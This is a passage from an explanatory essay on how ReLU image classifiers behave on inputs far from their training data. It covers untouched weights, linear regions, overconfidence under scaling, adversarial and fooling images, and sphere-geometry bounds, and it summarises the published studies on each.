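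Δw = −η × Σ δ_i x_i, with the sum running over the training images used in that step.

Every step adds a combination of training images to the weights. If a direction v is at right angles to every training image, so that v·x_i = 0 for all of them, then v·Δw is zero at every step. So v·w keeps its random starting value, as it did for a single weighted sum without a ReLU. Extra layers don't change this, because they affect only the numbers δ_i.

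*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) writes out the sum for a network h with one hidden layer and a squared error. Apart from a factor for the unit's output weight, a hidden unit's weights move along

−(1/n) × Σ (h(x_i) − y_i) x_i, with the sum running over the images that activate the unit.

Images that leave the unit at zero contribute nothing, so a unit that no training image activates doesn't change at all.

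Consider images of only two pixels, where the second pixel is 0 in every training image. The network has one unit and no bias, and its output is ReLU(w1 × x1 + w2 × x2). The training images are (1, 0), with a correct output of 1, and (2, 0), with a correct output of 2. Before training, w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 0.8, so the outputs are 0.5 and 1, which are too low by 0.5 and 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the sum in the formula is −0.5 × (1, 0) − 1 × (2, 0) = (−2.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the weights to (0.75, 0.8) and the second to (0.875, 0.8). Each step halves the gap between w1 and 1.

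The trained network gives the right answer for both training images, and it outputs 1.8 for the image (1, 1). A second network that starts with w2 = −0.6 ends up with the same outputs whenever the second pixel is 0, so images from the training source can't be used to distinguish the two networks. However, the second network outputs 0.4 for (1, 1).

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how strongly such leftover weights affect the output. Their network has one hidden layer of m units, and training changes only the weights into that layer. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, and ℓ of the d input directions are unused. Each initial weight has variance 1/d, so the part of each unit's weights that training doesn't change has a squared length of about ℓ/d. The output weights are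 ±1/√m. For an input that activates k units, the output's gradient in the unused directions therefore has a squared length of about (k/m) × (ℓ/d). Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is at least half of this with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the gradient's length is at least √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2), or about 0.35. Almost every random initialization produces this sensitivity, with a predictable size and a random direction. Under somewhat stronger conditions, it is large enough to allow adversarial examples.

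These results are exact for plain gradient descent without weight decay. Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight separately, can move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the images. Even with Adam, the weight for a pixel that is always 0 never changes.

### Why photographs leave few directions untouched

Real photographs don't meet the condition exactly, because camera noise means that no direction is likely to be at right angles to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. But the photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller than that of the first 216.

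This difference affects how quickly training sets the weights. When gradient descent fits a single weighted sum to centred images with a squared error, the weight along each of these directions approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the images' variance in that direction. The weight along an average weak direction takes about 250 times as many steps as the weight along an average strong one, and if training stops early, some of the random starting value remains.

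The handwritten digits of MNIST are closer to the two-pixel example, because some corner pixels are black in every training image. Preprocessing often shifts black to a value other than zero. The weights for these pixels then change during training, but all by the same amount, so the differences between them remain random.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-pixel network, the training error keeps moving w1 back towards 1, but nothing stops w2 from shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, w2 halves about every 14,000 steps. Given enough steps, the output for (1, 1) approaches 1 whatever value w2 started with, even though the training images contain no information about the second pixel. Melamed and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty on large weights, or smaller initial weights, can also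 make their network much less sensitive in the unused directions.

Convolution weakens the argument further, because a first-layer channel that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, shared by all positions. Its gradient is a sum over patches, and CIFAR-10 contains about 51 million patches, one per position in each photograph. These patches vary in all 27 directions, so they provide evidence about every weight in the channel, including any that affect its response to static.

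The derivation also applies to later layers if we replace the image x_i with its representation in the previous layer. Training changes a later layer's weights only along the representations that training images produce. An unusual input can therefore pass through well-trained first-layer channels and still produce a combination of activations in a direction along which training never changed the next layer's weights.

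### Linear regions around training images

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which simplifies to a single linear function plus a constant. Each pattern of active and inactive units that can occur therefore has its own linear region, a flat-sided part of the input space where one such function gives the output.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, give a small example with two inputs, each −1 or 1. The output should be positive if the inputs differ and negative if they are the same. This network solves the problem with two ReLU units:

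f(x, y) = 2 × ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4 × ReLU(x + y) − 1

If x + y is above 0, both units are active and f = −2x − 2y + 1. Between −1 and 0, only the first unit is active and f = 2x + 2y + 1. Below −1, both are inactive and f = −1. Two units have four possible on-off patterns, but there are only three regions because the fourth pattern would need x + y to be both above 0 and below −1.

Larger networks have far too many regions to list. Sattelberg and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of regions in trained networks grew as the number of ReLU units raised to the power of the input dimension. They also observe that complex networks with high-dimensional inputs typically have more regions than training examples. Most regions in such networks therefore contain no training image. The linear functions on these regions are still constrained, because each one comes from the same weight matrices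 with some rows set to zero.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured how networks behave differently near their training data and far from it. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units and no biases, using MNIST, and averaged the results over 128 training runs.

The first measure was the Jacobian norm. The network turns its ten scores f_1, …, f_10 into probabilities with the softmax, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r). The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each probability changes with each pixel, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding small random noise of variance ε to every pixel produces an expected squared change in the probabilities of about ε times the squared norm. The second measure was the number of transitions, which are the points along a path through the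 input space where a ReLU unit switches on or off. More transitions over the same distance mean that the path crosses more linear regions.

Novak and colleagues took these measurements along three kinds of closed path, with about a million points on each. The first was a random ellipse, which almost never passes near a digit. The second passed through three training digits of different classes, with blends of the digits in between. The third did the same with three training digits of one class. Its blends probably look more like real digits than the second path's, since a mixture of two 1s resembles a 1 more than a mixture of a 1 and an 8 does.

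Both measures dropped sharply near the training digits and rose between them. They rose further on the path through different classes than on the path through a single class. On random ellipses, they stayed about the same. Novak and colleagues also took a flat slice through three training images and plotted the boundaries where units in the last hidden layer of another network switched. After training, few of these boundaries crossed the areas around the three images.

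Average sensitivity is flat around the random ellipses because of how Novak and colleagues built them. They drew two axes, a and b, with independent normal entries, and the point at angle θ is a × cos θ + b × sin θ. Its entries have the same normal distribution at every θ, so sensitivity averaged over many ellipses must also be the same at every θ. The drop in sensitivity near the training digits is more informative.

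Part of the fall in the Jacobian norm comes from softmax. When one probability is close to 1, even a fairly large change in the scores hardly affects it. Novak and colleagues derive an approximation for this effect, assuming the scores are equally sensitive to the input everywhere. By this approximation, the norm is about 260 times larger when all ten classes have a probability of 10% than when the correct class has 99.9%. A network that gives training digits very high probabilities will therefore have a low Jacobian norm near them for this reason alone. The transition count doesn't involve softmax, so its drop is better evidence that training changed the network's internal behaviour around the data.

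A network can also be wrong where its sensitivity is low. In a separate experiment, Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images with Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The norm is an average over directions, so some directions can have a much larger effect than it suggests. The network's ten output probabilities add up to one, so they can vary in only nine independent ways. In a space of 784 pixels, the most sensitive direction therefore has at least √(784/9), or about nine, times the effect of a typical random direction. This helps explain how a network can resist random noise around a photograph and still have adversarial examples there.

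The networks had no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies all the scores by that number and leaves every unit's on-off state unchanged. The transition counts therefore depend on an input's direction from the origin rather than its distance. Novak and colleagues considered only fully connected networks and left other architectures for future work. A convolutional network's sensitivity could differ between inputs near photographs and inputs far from them in a way that a fully connected network's does not.

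The measure-zero objection therefore has experimental support in the case of sensitivity. Someone who measured these networks only on digits would conclude that small changes have little effect, which is false at typical points of the input space. Novak and colleagues say that comparing networks by a property like sensitivity should always take the inputs into account.

### What happens when an input is scaled up

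Distance from the training data can make a network more confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for classifiers built from ReLUs and other piecewise linear steps. Here, confidence means the largest softmax probability. Take almost any input x, multiply all its values by a number α, and let α grow. The proof follows the resulting straight line away from the origin:

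1. The network has finitely many linear regions. Each is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it.
2. The ray can therefore change regions only finitely often. Beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the score for class k is α × (v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The first part grows with α and the second doesn't.
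4. One class has the largest v_k·x, unless there is an exact tie. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
5. Softmax depends exponentially on these leads, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

With ten classes, a network assigns 99.9% confidence to a class when its logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1. The direction of the ray determines which class the network predicts, and x doesn't have to resemble anything in that class.

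The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network, but Sattelberg and colleagues' small network shows how the condition can fail. If f is the score for one class and the other class's score is fixed at 0, both scores are constant wherever x + y is below −1, so moving further out along (−1, −1) never raises the confidence. Along (1, 1), f falls without limit and the confidence approaches 1. In a large network, the scores would become constant in this way only if all the units in some layer were inactive, which is much less likely.

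Image files limit pixel values to a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying uniform noise by increasing values of α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, so the researchers also clipped them to the permitted range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. In a separate test, they blurred noise images, searched for the most confidently classified image near each one, and recorded the average confidence before and after the search. The table gives their results for normally trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10.

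| Training set | Confidence on its test images | Confidence on blurred noise | Confidence after the search | Median α for 99.9% | Clipped images above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images show that very high confidence also occurs on valid images that look nothing like photographs. They differ from typical static too, and a uniform draw would almost never produce one. At α = 8.1, clipping sets every value above about an eighth of the maximum to the maximum. This applies to 88% of the values, so the picture is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured pixels.

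The scaling test offers some evidence about typical inputs. Since the median α was above 1, the network's confidence was below 99.9% on most of the unscaled static images. Hein and colleagues drew 10,000 of these images. If a property held for all 10,000, then by the 3/n rule we could be 95% confident that it held for at least 99.97% of the input space. Anyone who requires findings about "almost all" inputs can therefore get them fairly easily by testing static.

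The growing confidence comes from the architecture, and networks of different types trained on the same images can behave in opposite ways far from them. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

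### How outputs change under realistic shifts

Most unusual images that a network receives in practice are sketches, blurred photographs or pictures from another camera, not scaled-up static. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested shifts of this kind and found that the outputs tend towards a constant. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the output that would give the lowest average training error if it were used for every input. For a classifier, this is the set of class frequencies in the training data, which are 10% for each class in CIFAR-10.

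Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs from a different source or with added corruption. For example, they tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs on sketches and artistic renditions, and tested others on blurred faces or skin images from other countries. Most of the networks were convolutional, and one was a language model. For image datasets, they estimated the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, using features from another network. The classifier's score ranges from 0.5, when it can't tell them apart, to 1, when it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution.

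Kang and colleagues showed that the simpler explanation, that unfamiliar images just produce smaller outputs, cannot fully explain this behaviour. They used networks that predict a number and the uncertainty of that number. These networks predicted more uncertainty as the shift grew, so one of their outputs became larger. Smaller outputs could explain the behaviour of a classifier, because smaller scores are closer together and equal scores mean equal probabilities.

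Kang and colleagues explain this behaviour by changes in the later layers. Let φ be an input's representation, W the next layer's weights and b its biases, so that the layer computes ReLU(Wφ + b). As they rotated MNIST digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the size of Wφ in the networks' later layers fell, and a smaller part of φ lay along the directions to which W responds most strongly. They then replaced the signal entering a late layer with zero, so that only the biases from that layer onward affected the output. The output was close to the optimal constant solution.

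This fits the derivation for later layers. Training builds up W only along the representations of training images, so if the leftover random weights are small, a representation that points elsewhere can get only a weak response, and the output is predictable. The same restriction produced random behaviour in the two-pixel example because the leftover weights were larger there. Weight decay reduces these weights.

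Kang and colleagues also mathematically analysed deep ReLU networks with no biases, or with a bias only in the last layer. Under their assumptions, training favours weight matrices that respond to little more than one direction, so inputs that lie mostly outside that direction produce small outputs. The analysis does not cover the biases in ordinary networks or the finite length of training. The measurements provide broader support, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in a ResNet50, a much larger convolutional network, when they compared ImageNet photographs with sketches and renditions. Smaller networks behaved similarly with and without normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network.

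The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger representations than ordinary test digits and moved the outputs further from the constant. In networks that estimate age from photographs of faces, blur brought the predictions closer to the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, pushed them away. The predicted ages rose with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an input very unlike the training images can still strongly activate something the network learned from them.

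Kang and colleagues point out that the estimate of the shift's size could be large for a distinctive subset of the training images, even if the network handles that subset well. For the language dataset, they kept only the new examples that the network got wrong, which makes a fall in confidence more likely. This selection applies to only one of the eight datasets, and the image results don't depend on it.

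The practical effect of the drift depends on what the network predicts. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network estimated the reward for naming each CIFAR-10 class or for declining to answer. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −4, and declining earned 0. Naming a fixed class is right for a tenth of the images, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Declining is therefore the best choice when the output is constant, and the network chose it more often as they added noise. An ordinary classifier must always name a class, even when its probabilities are close to equal.

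### Why confidence can rise in one test and fall in the other

Both results follow from the size of the input's signal relative to the biases. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the image's content changes while its pixel values stay within their usual range. Less of the signal gets through the later layers, so the biases make up more of the output. In their theorem, Hein and colleagues multiply a fixed input by a factor α that grows without limit. The signal eventually grows in proportion to α while the biases stay the same, so their share of the output shrinks towards zero.

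Suppose the biases treat ten classes equally and an ordinary photograph gives the right class a lead of 8 over each of the others. The network's confidence is then 99.7%. If a sketch of the same object produces one eighth of the signal, the lead falls to 1 and the confidence to 23%. Multiplying the sketch's pixel values by 10 would raise the lead to 10 and the confidence to 99.96%, assuming that no unit switches on or off along the way. The response is still weak relative to the size of the input, but a large enough input produces high confidence anyway.

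Both tendencies appear in Hein and colleagues' results. Average confidence was lower on blurred noise than on test photographs for all four datasets, as Kang and colleagues' finding suggests. But on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 0.949 to 0.825, far above the 0.1 of the constant prediction. Outputs tend to move toward the constant but can stop well short of it. The theorem doesn't specify how large α has to be, and the median α ranged from 1.5 to 28.1.

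Novak and colleagues found higher sensitivity away from the data, whereas the drift toward a constant should make outputs change little there. The two findings could be compatible because softmax probabilities respond most to changes in the scores when the prediction is uncertain. A weaker signal can therefore make outputs more alike overall while making the probabilities more sensitive to small changes in the image. This doesn't show that the effect occurred in either study, and the studies used different networks and different kinds of input.

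### Adding noise to the training set

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be less confident on noise. In one version, half of each training batch was blurred noise. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% with or without this change, but average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100. Networks with the same accuracy on test photographs can therefore differ greatly in their confidence on noise. At least for this measure, the result supports the objection's premise that training on photographs leaves much of a network's behaviour on other inputs undetermined.

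Adding noise images to the training data affected confidence on other images unevenly. Average confidence on SVHN's house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327, although the network never trained on them. On CIFAR-100 photographs it hardly changed, from 0.764 to 0.761. A search near the noise images still found ones with an average confidence of 0.985. Training on noise samples had corrected the network's behaviour on similar samples, but not on nearby images that random sampling would miss.

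Another version searched during training for the most confidently classified image near each noise image, and then lowered the confidence there. On CIFAR-10, a longer search after training reached an average confidence of only 0.112, and the network's test error was 8.44%. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was again 0.764. Scaling static still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts, but the median α rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

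*SPOOF* (2025) applies a related test to ImageNet classifiers. It uses simple pixel changes to produce fooling images, which a classifier assigns to a chosen class although they don't show an object of that class. The tests cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes and record the classifier's confidence and the share of pixels changed. They also include classifiers retrained with an extra "fooling" class, whose training examples are again only a sample. Hein and colleagues' first noise-trained network shows why a retrained classifier needs a fresh search. Its confidence was low on ordinary noise but not on nearby images found by a search.

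## What do adversarial inputs show about findings made on natural images?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also made an early version of the measure-zero objection. They interpreted units by the held-out images that activated them most strongly, but warned that this kind of analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain". Their evidence came from images so close to ordinary photographs that people can hardly tell them apart.

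### Small changes that alter the prediction

For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign l to x + r, with every pixel value still in the permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised

c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is the error the network would have on the altered image if l were the right answer. A large c favours small changes and a small c favours reaching the label. They adjusted c until the search produced a small change that still gave the label l.

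The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network. One network was AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The average distortion for 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

This result contradicted an assumption that had seemed too obvious to test, that networks would give the same label to a photograph and a near copy. The assumption was natural because networks already gave the same label to photographs of one object from different angles, which are far apart in pixel values. Tests with random noise also seemed to support it. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with MNIST digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable. Changes found by search reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

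Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the same contrast on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes and searched for an adversarial change to each image. When the search found one of length δ, they also tried 2,000 random changes with lengths of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times δ. Even random changes ten times as long as the adversarial one mostly left the label unchanged.

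Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near a photograph and lies at distance δ from it. Only the component of a change perpendicular to the boundary moves the image towards or away from it. For a random change of length r in n dimensions, this component has a standard deviation of r/√n. With 3,072 pixel values, √n is about 55, so a random change of length 10δ typically moves the image only 0.18δ towards or away from the boundary. Crossing the boundary would take a move of 5.5 standard deviations, which happens less than once in 60 million draws, so a test with 2,000 draws would almost certainly miss it.

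Adding noise to the training images worked no better. When Sutton and colleagues made large random changes, the networks lost a lot of accuracy and remained about as vulnerable to the search for adversarial inputs.

Even a correct and well-supported finding that a network is stable under random noise can therefore be almost no evidence about how it handles the worst nearby image. Knowing that the network is continuous doesn't help much either. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product over the eight layers is about 790,000, not counting the normalisation layers. They point out that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

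### Images that share a representation without looking alike

Researchers often assume that two images with similar representations in a late layer have similar content. This assumption works well for photographs, where the nearest neighbours of a dog picture are usually other dog pictures. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that it fails for images altered by a search algorithm.

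They took two photographs, a source and a guide, and changed the source until its representation resembled the guide's. If φ(I) is the representation of image I in the chosen layer, the search minimised

‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖²

while keeping every pixel value within 10 grey levels of the source. People see the source photograph in the result, with little or no trace of the guide. The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its seventh layer, the last one before the class scores.

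The search didn't use class labels, yet in 100 random pairs CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 it gave the guide's. Sabour and colleagues also found that, in the seventh layer, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and shared at least two of the three in 95%.

Sabour and colleagues checked in two ways whether the altered images had strange representations that a researcher could spot. They fitted a simple probability model to the representations around each guide, and they compared the directions from the altered image to nearby points with the directions from ordinary neighbours. By both measures, the altered image looked like a typical member of the guide's neighbourhood. The results were similar for guides from the training and validation sets, so they don't seem to depend on whether the network had seen the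 guide.

The images within 10 grey levels of one photograph of 227 by 227 pixels make up only about 10^−168,000 of the input space, but there are some 10^204,000 of them, which leaves plenty of room for altered images like these. A photographer would almost never produce an image whose representation matches that of a different picture, so closeness in a late layer is still good evidence that two photographs are alike. The stronger claim that the layer encodes what an image looks like is false for this network. The match is also partly specific to the network. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

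### How large is the set of adversarial examples?

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on test images yet make errors on inputs very close to them. They suggested that adversarial examples might have extremely low probability but still be dense, "much like the rational numbers". Every interval on the number line contains infinitely many rational numbers (fractions), but together they have measure zero. If adversarial examples were like this, a defender of photograph-based findings could dismiss them for having measure zero, as critics do with photographs.

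Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be very rare but dense, like the rational numbers, though they said they didn't know how often such examples occur. The comparison can't be literally right for a continuous network, because any prediction without a tie for the top class holds throughout a small ball around the image. Adversarial examples therefore have positive volume, and they aren't dense, since the ball around a correctly classified photograph contains none.

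Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, investigated how large the regions around adversarial images are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and the OverFeat network for ImageNet. They then added random noise to each adversarial image and to its original, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the labels. Moving all the images out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the distortion that had put them there. They conclude that adversarial images are not isolated points. The labels of the original images were much more stable under noise than those of the adversarial images.

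Both observations fit the flat-boundary picture. A search that stops soon after the label changes leaves the image just past the boundary. Random noise of any strength then pushes it back across less than half the time, though the noise may also push it into a third class. The original photograph is further from the boundary, and random noise rarely points towards it. An adversarial image can therefore keep its label under noise without being in a special pocket, because it may be near the edge of a very large region that belongs to another class.

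In almost every experiment Tabacof and Valle ran on OverFeat with noise as strong as the original distortion, either all the noisy copies kept their label or all of them lost it. Their averages therefore hide large differences between images. A flat boundary right beside the image would have given mixed results, so that picture is only approximate. Their probes also measure how much of the nearby volume is adversarial, not the probability of meeting an adversarial example among photographs.

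### How a rare set can be close to almost every point

The useful part of the comparison with the rational numbers is that errors can be both rare and close to almost everything. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for the concentric spheres in the experiment that Davis describes. Suppose that the spheres have 500 dimensions and that a network misclassifies 1% of the inner one, which has a radius of 1. The largest possible average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error follows in four steps:

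1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a mean square of 1/500. For a random point, a coordinate is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.0447.
2. Of all sets with a given share of the surface, the one with the largest average distance from a random point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Let the cap consist of the points whose first coordinate is above h.
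3. A normal variable is more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. The cap therefore covers 1% of the sphere if h = 2.326 × 0.0447 = 0.104.
4. A point with first coordinate x₁ is about h − x₁ away from the cap. Since x₁ averages zero, the average distance is about 0.104.

Any other arrangement of the errors would put them closer on average. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the limit is approximately

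d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

Two random points x and y on the sphere are much further apart. Their squared distance is 2 − 2x·y, and x·y is nearly always close to zero, so the distance is about √2, or 1.41. A typical point is therefore more than 13 times as far from another typical point as it is from the errors. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface would be about 1.2 away on average, and two random points would be about 1.3 apart, so the errors would be nearly as far away as a random point.

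As errors become rarer, their distance from random points grows only slowly. In 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1% to less than 2 in a million to double the maximum distance from 0.104. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million test points, half of them on the inner sphere. A search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By the 3/n rule, the error rate there was probably below 3 in 10 million, and the formula gives a maximum distance of 0.22 at that rate. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

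The search moved only along the sphere, so all these errors are on the data manifold. These errors are a counterexample to the idea, which Dziugaite and colleagues favoured, that adversarial examples have to lie off the manifold, but they don't show that the idea is wrong for photographs.

The spheres also show that a classifier can be highly accurate without measuring distance from the centre, which is what separates the two classes. That distance depends on all of a point's coordinates, but in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of them and still make fewer than one error in a billion, because the squares of the other 38% nearly always add up to about 38% of the total. A researcher who found that this classifier was right on every sampled point might conclude that it measures distance from the centre. A search would find the errors by keeping a point at the same distance from the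 centre while making the ignored coordinates account for more of that distance.

These errors are not inevitable in high dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared units on an unlimited supply of points, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. The theorem applies only if there is some error, and it relies on the sphere being the same in all directions. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which allows errors to be further away. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so geometry alone doesn't explain why they are so close. A second hypothetical set, in a direction where the digits hardly vary, covers 0.01% of them and is only 0.084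 away on average. This is what one would expect if training does little to determine how the network behaves in such directions.

### Distances to the boundary for photographs and for static

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) studies untrained networks with random weights and very wide layers. With high probability, the smallest change that alters the label of a given input is at least 1/√n of the input's length, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This has the same dependence on n as the upper limit on the spheres. A change in a direction fixed in advance can typically reach a constant fraction of the input's length without altering the label. Untrained networks are thus also far more sensitive to changes found by search than to random ones, so training on photographs can't be the only cause of this difference.

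De Palma and colleagues then trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes. They measured the distance from static, training images and test images to the nearest adversarial example that an attack could find. On CIFAR-10, training reduced this distance to roughly a third for both static and photographs. On MNIST, it reduced the distance for static but hardly changed it for digits.

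The MNIST result depends on which inputs are tested. A researcher who tested only digits would report that training has little effect on the distance to the boundary, which is wrong for static. On CIFAR-10, a researcher who tested only natural images would get the direction of the effect right for static too. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the digits' uniform background and layout make it easier for a network to keep them away from the boundary. They also note that their CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with a gap of 16.3 percentage points between training and test performance, so the networks may have relied on noise-like signals.

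### Unrecognisable images that a network labels with confidence

Adversarial changes to a photograph must leave it recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) dropped this requirement and searched for any image that a network would classify with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps one image for each class, the one for which the network's confidence in that class is highest so far. At each step it randomly alters one of these images, and the altered image replaces the stored one in every class where it gets higher confidence.

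They encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value started as uniform random noise and changed independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. The table shows the median confidence across classes for LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST digits, and for AlexNet.

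| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People who don't know the intended class wouldn't recognise it in these images. The search from static mostly failed to find images that AlexNet classified with high confidence, though it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The search using patterned images did much better in a quarter of the time, with a median confidence similar to that for real photographs.

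Distance from photographs isn't enough to explain such failures, though Sabour and colleagues regard them as unsurprising because natural images occupy only a small volume of the space and the images that cause the failures are far outside it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested AlexNet on patterned images from a website where people choose which images to evolve further. These weren't photographs either, and they came from the same kind of encoding as the images that caused the failures, yet AlexNet's top label often agreed with what people called them. AlexNet and people disagreed when the network's own score guided the search.

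The fooling images also suggest how the network processes photographs. Many repeat one element of an object several times, such as the stitching on a baseball or the buttons of a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. They infer that such networks rely more on local details than on an object's overall structure, since a network that relied on structure should give a lower score to an object with too many parts. This would have been hard to notice in photographs, where a baseball normally has the right amount of stitching. But the inference comes from unusual images, and testing it on photographs would require rearranging or removing parts of real objects and checking whether the label changes.

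### AlexNet and the human brain

Neuroscientists use image networks as models of human vision, partly because a network's activations on a photograph can predict brain activity in a person viewing it. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018), Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested whether this relationship holds for adversarial images. They made two counterparts of each of 40 ImageNet photographs. One looked like noise to people, but AlexNet assigned it to the photograph's class with 99% confidence. The other looked like the photograph, but AlexNet assigned it to a wrong class with more than 99% confidence.

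Three people, one of them an author, viewed all 120 images while fMRI recorded their brain activity. Zhang and colleagues then used the 40 photographs to fit models, each predicting the response of one brain area in one person from the activations in one AlexNet layer. Five brain areas, eight layers and three people gave 120 models. On the altered photographs, 113 of the models predicted responses significantly better than chance. On the noise images, only 9 did, and about 6 would be expected to even if none of the models worked.

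The claim that AlexNet's activations predict brain responses therefore held for photographs and for slightly altered photographs, but mostly failed for noise. The altered photographs were a weak test because each was almost identical to a photograph used to fit the model, so a model that had memorised the 40 responses could also have done well. A better test would use altered versions of new photographs. This problem doesn't affect the noise result, though a study with three people could have missed a weak relationship.

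Zhang and colleagues also measured how the 40 images of each kind differed from one another, then compared these patterns of differences across the kinds. In every brain area they examined, the photographs' pattern was more like that of their altered versions than that of the noise images. The same was broadly true of AlexNet's first seven layers, even though AlexNet gave the noise images the photographs' labels. The noise images' pattern was the closer match only in the output layer. Zhang and colleagues find it astonishing that no earlier layer reflects the network's eventual classification.

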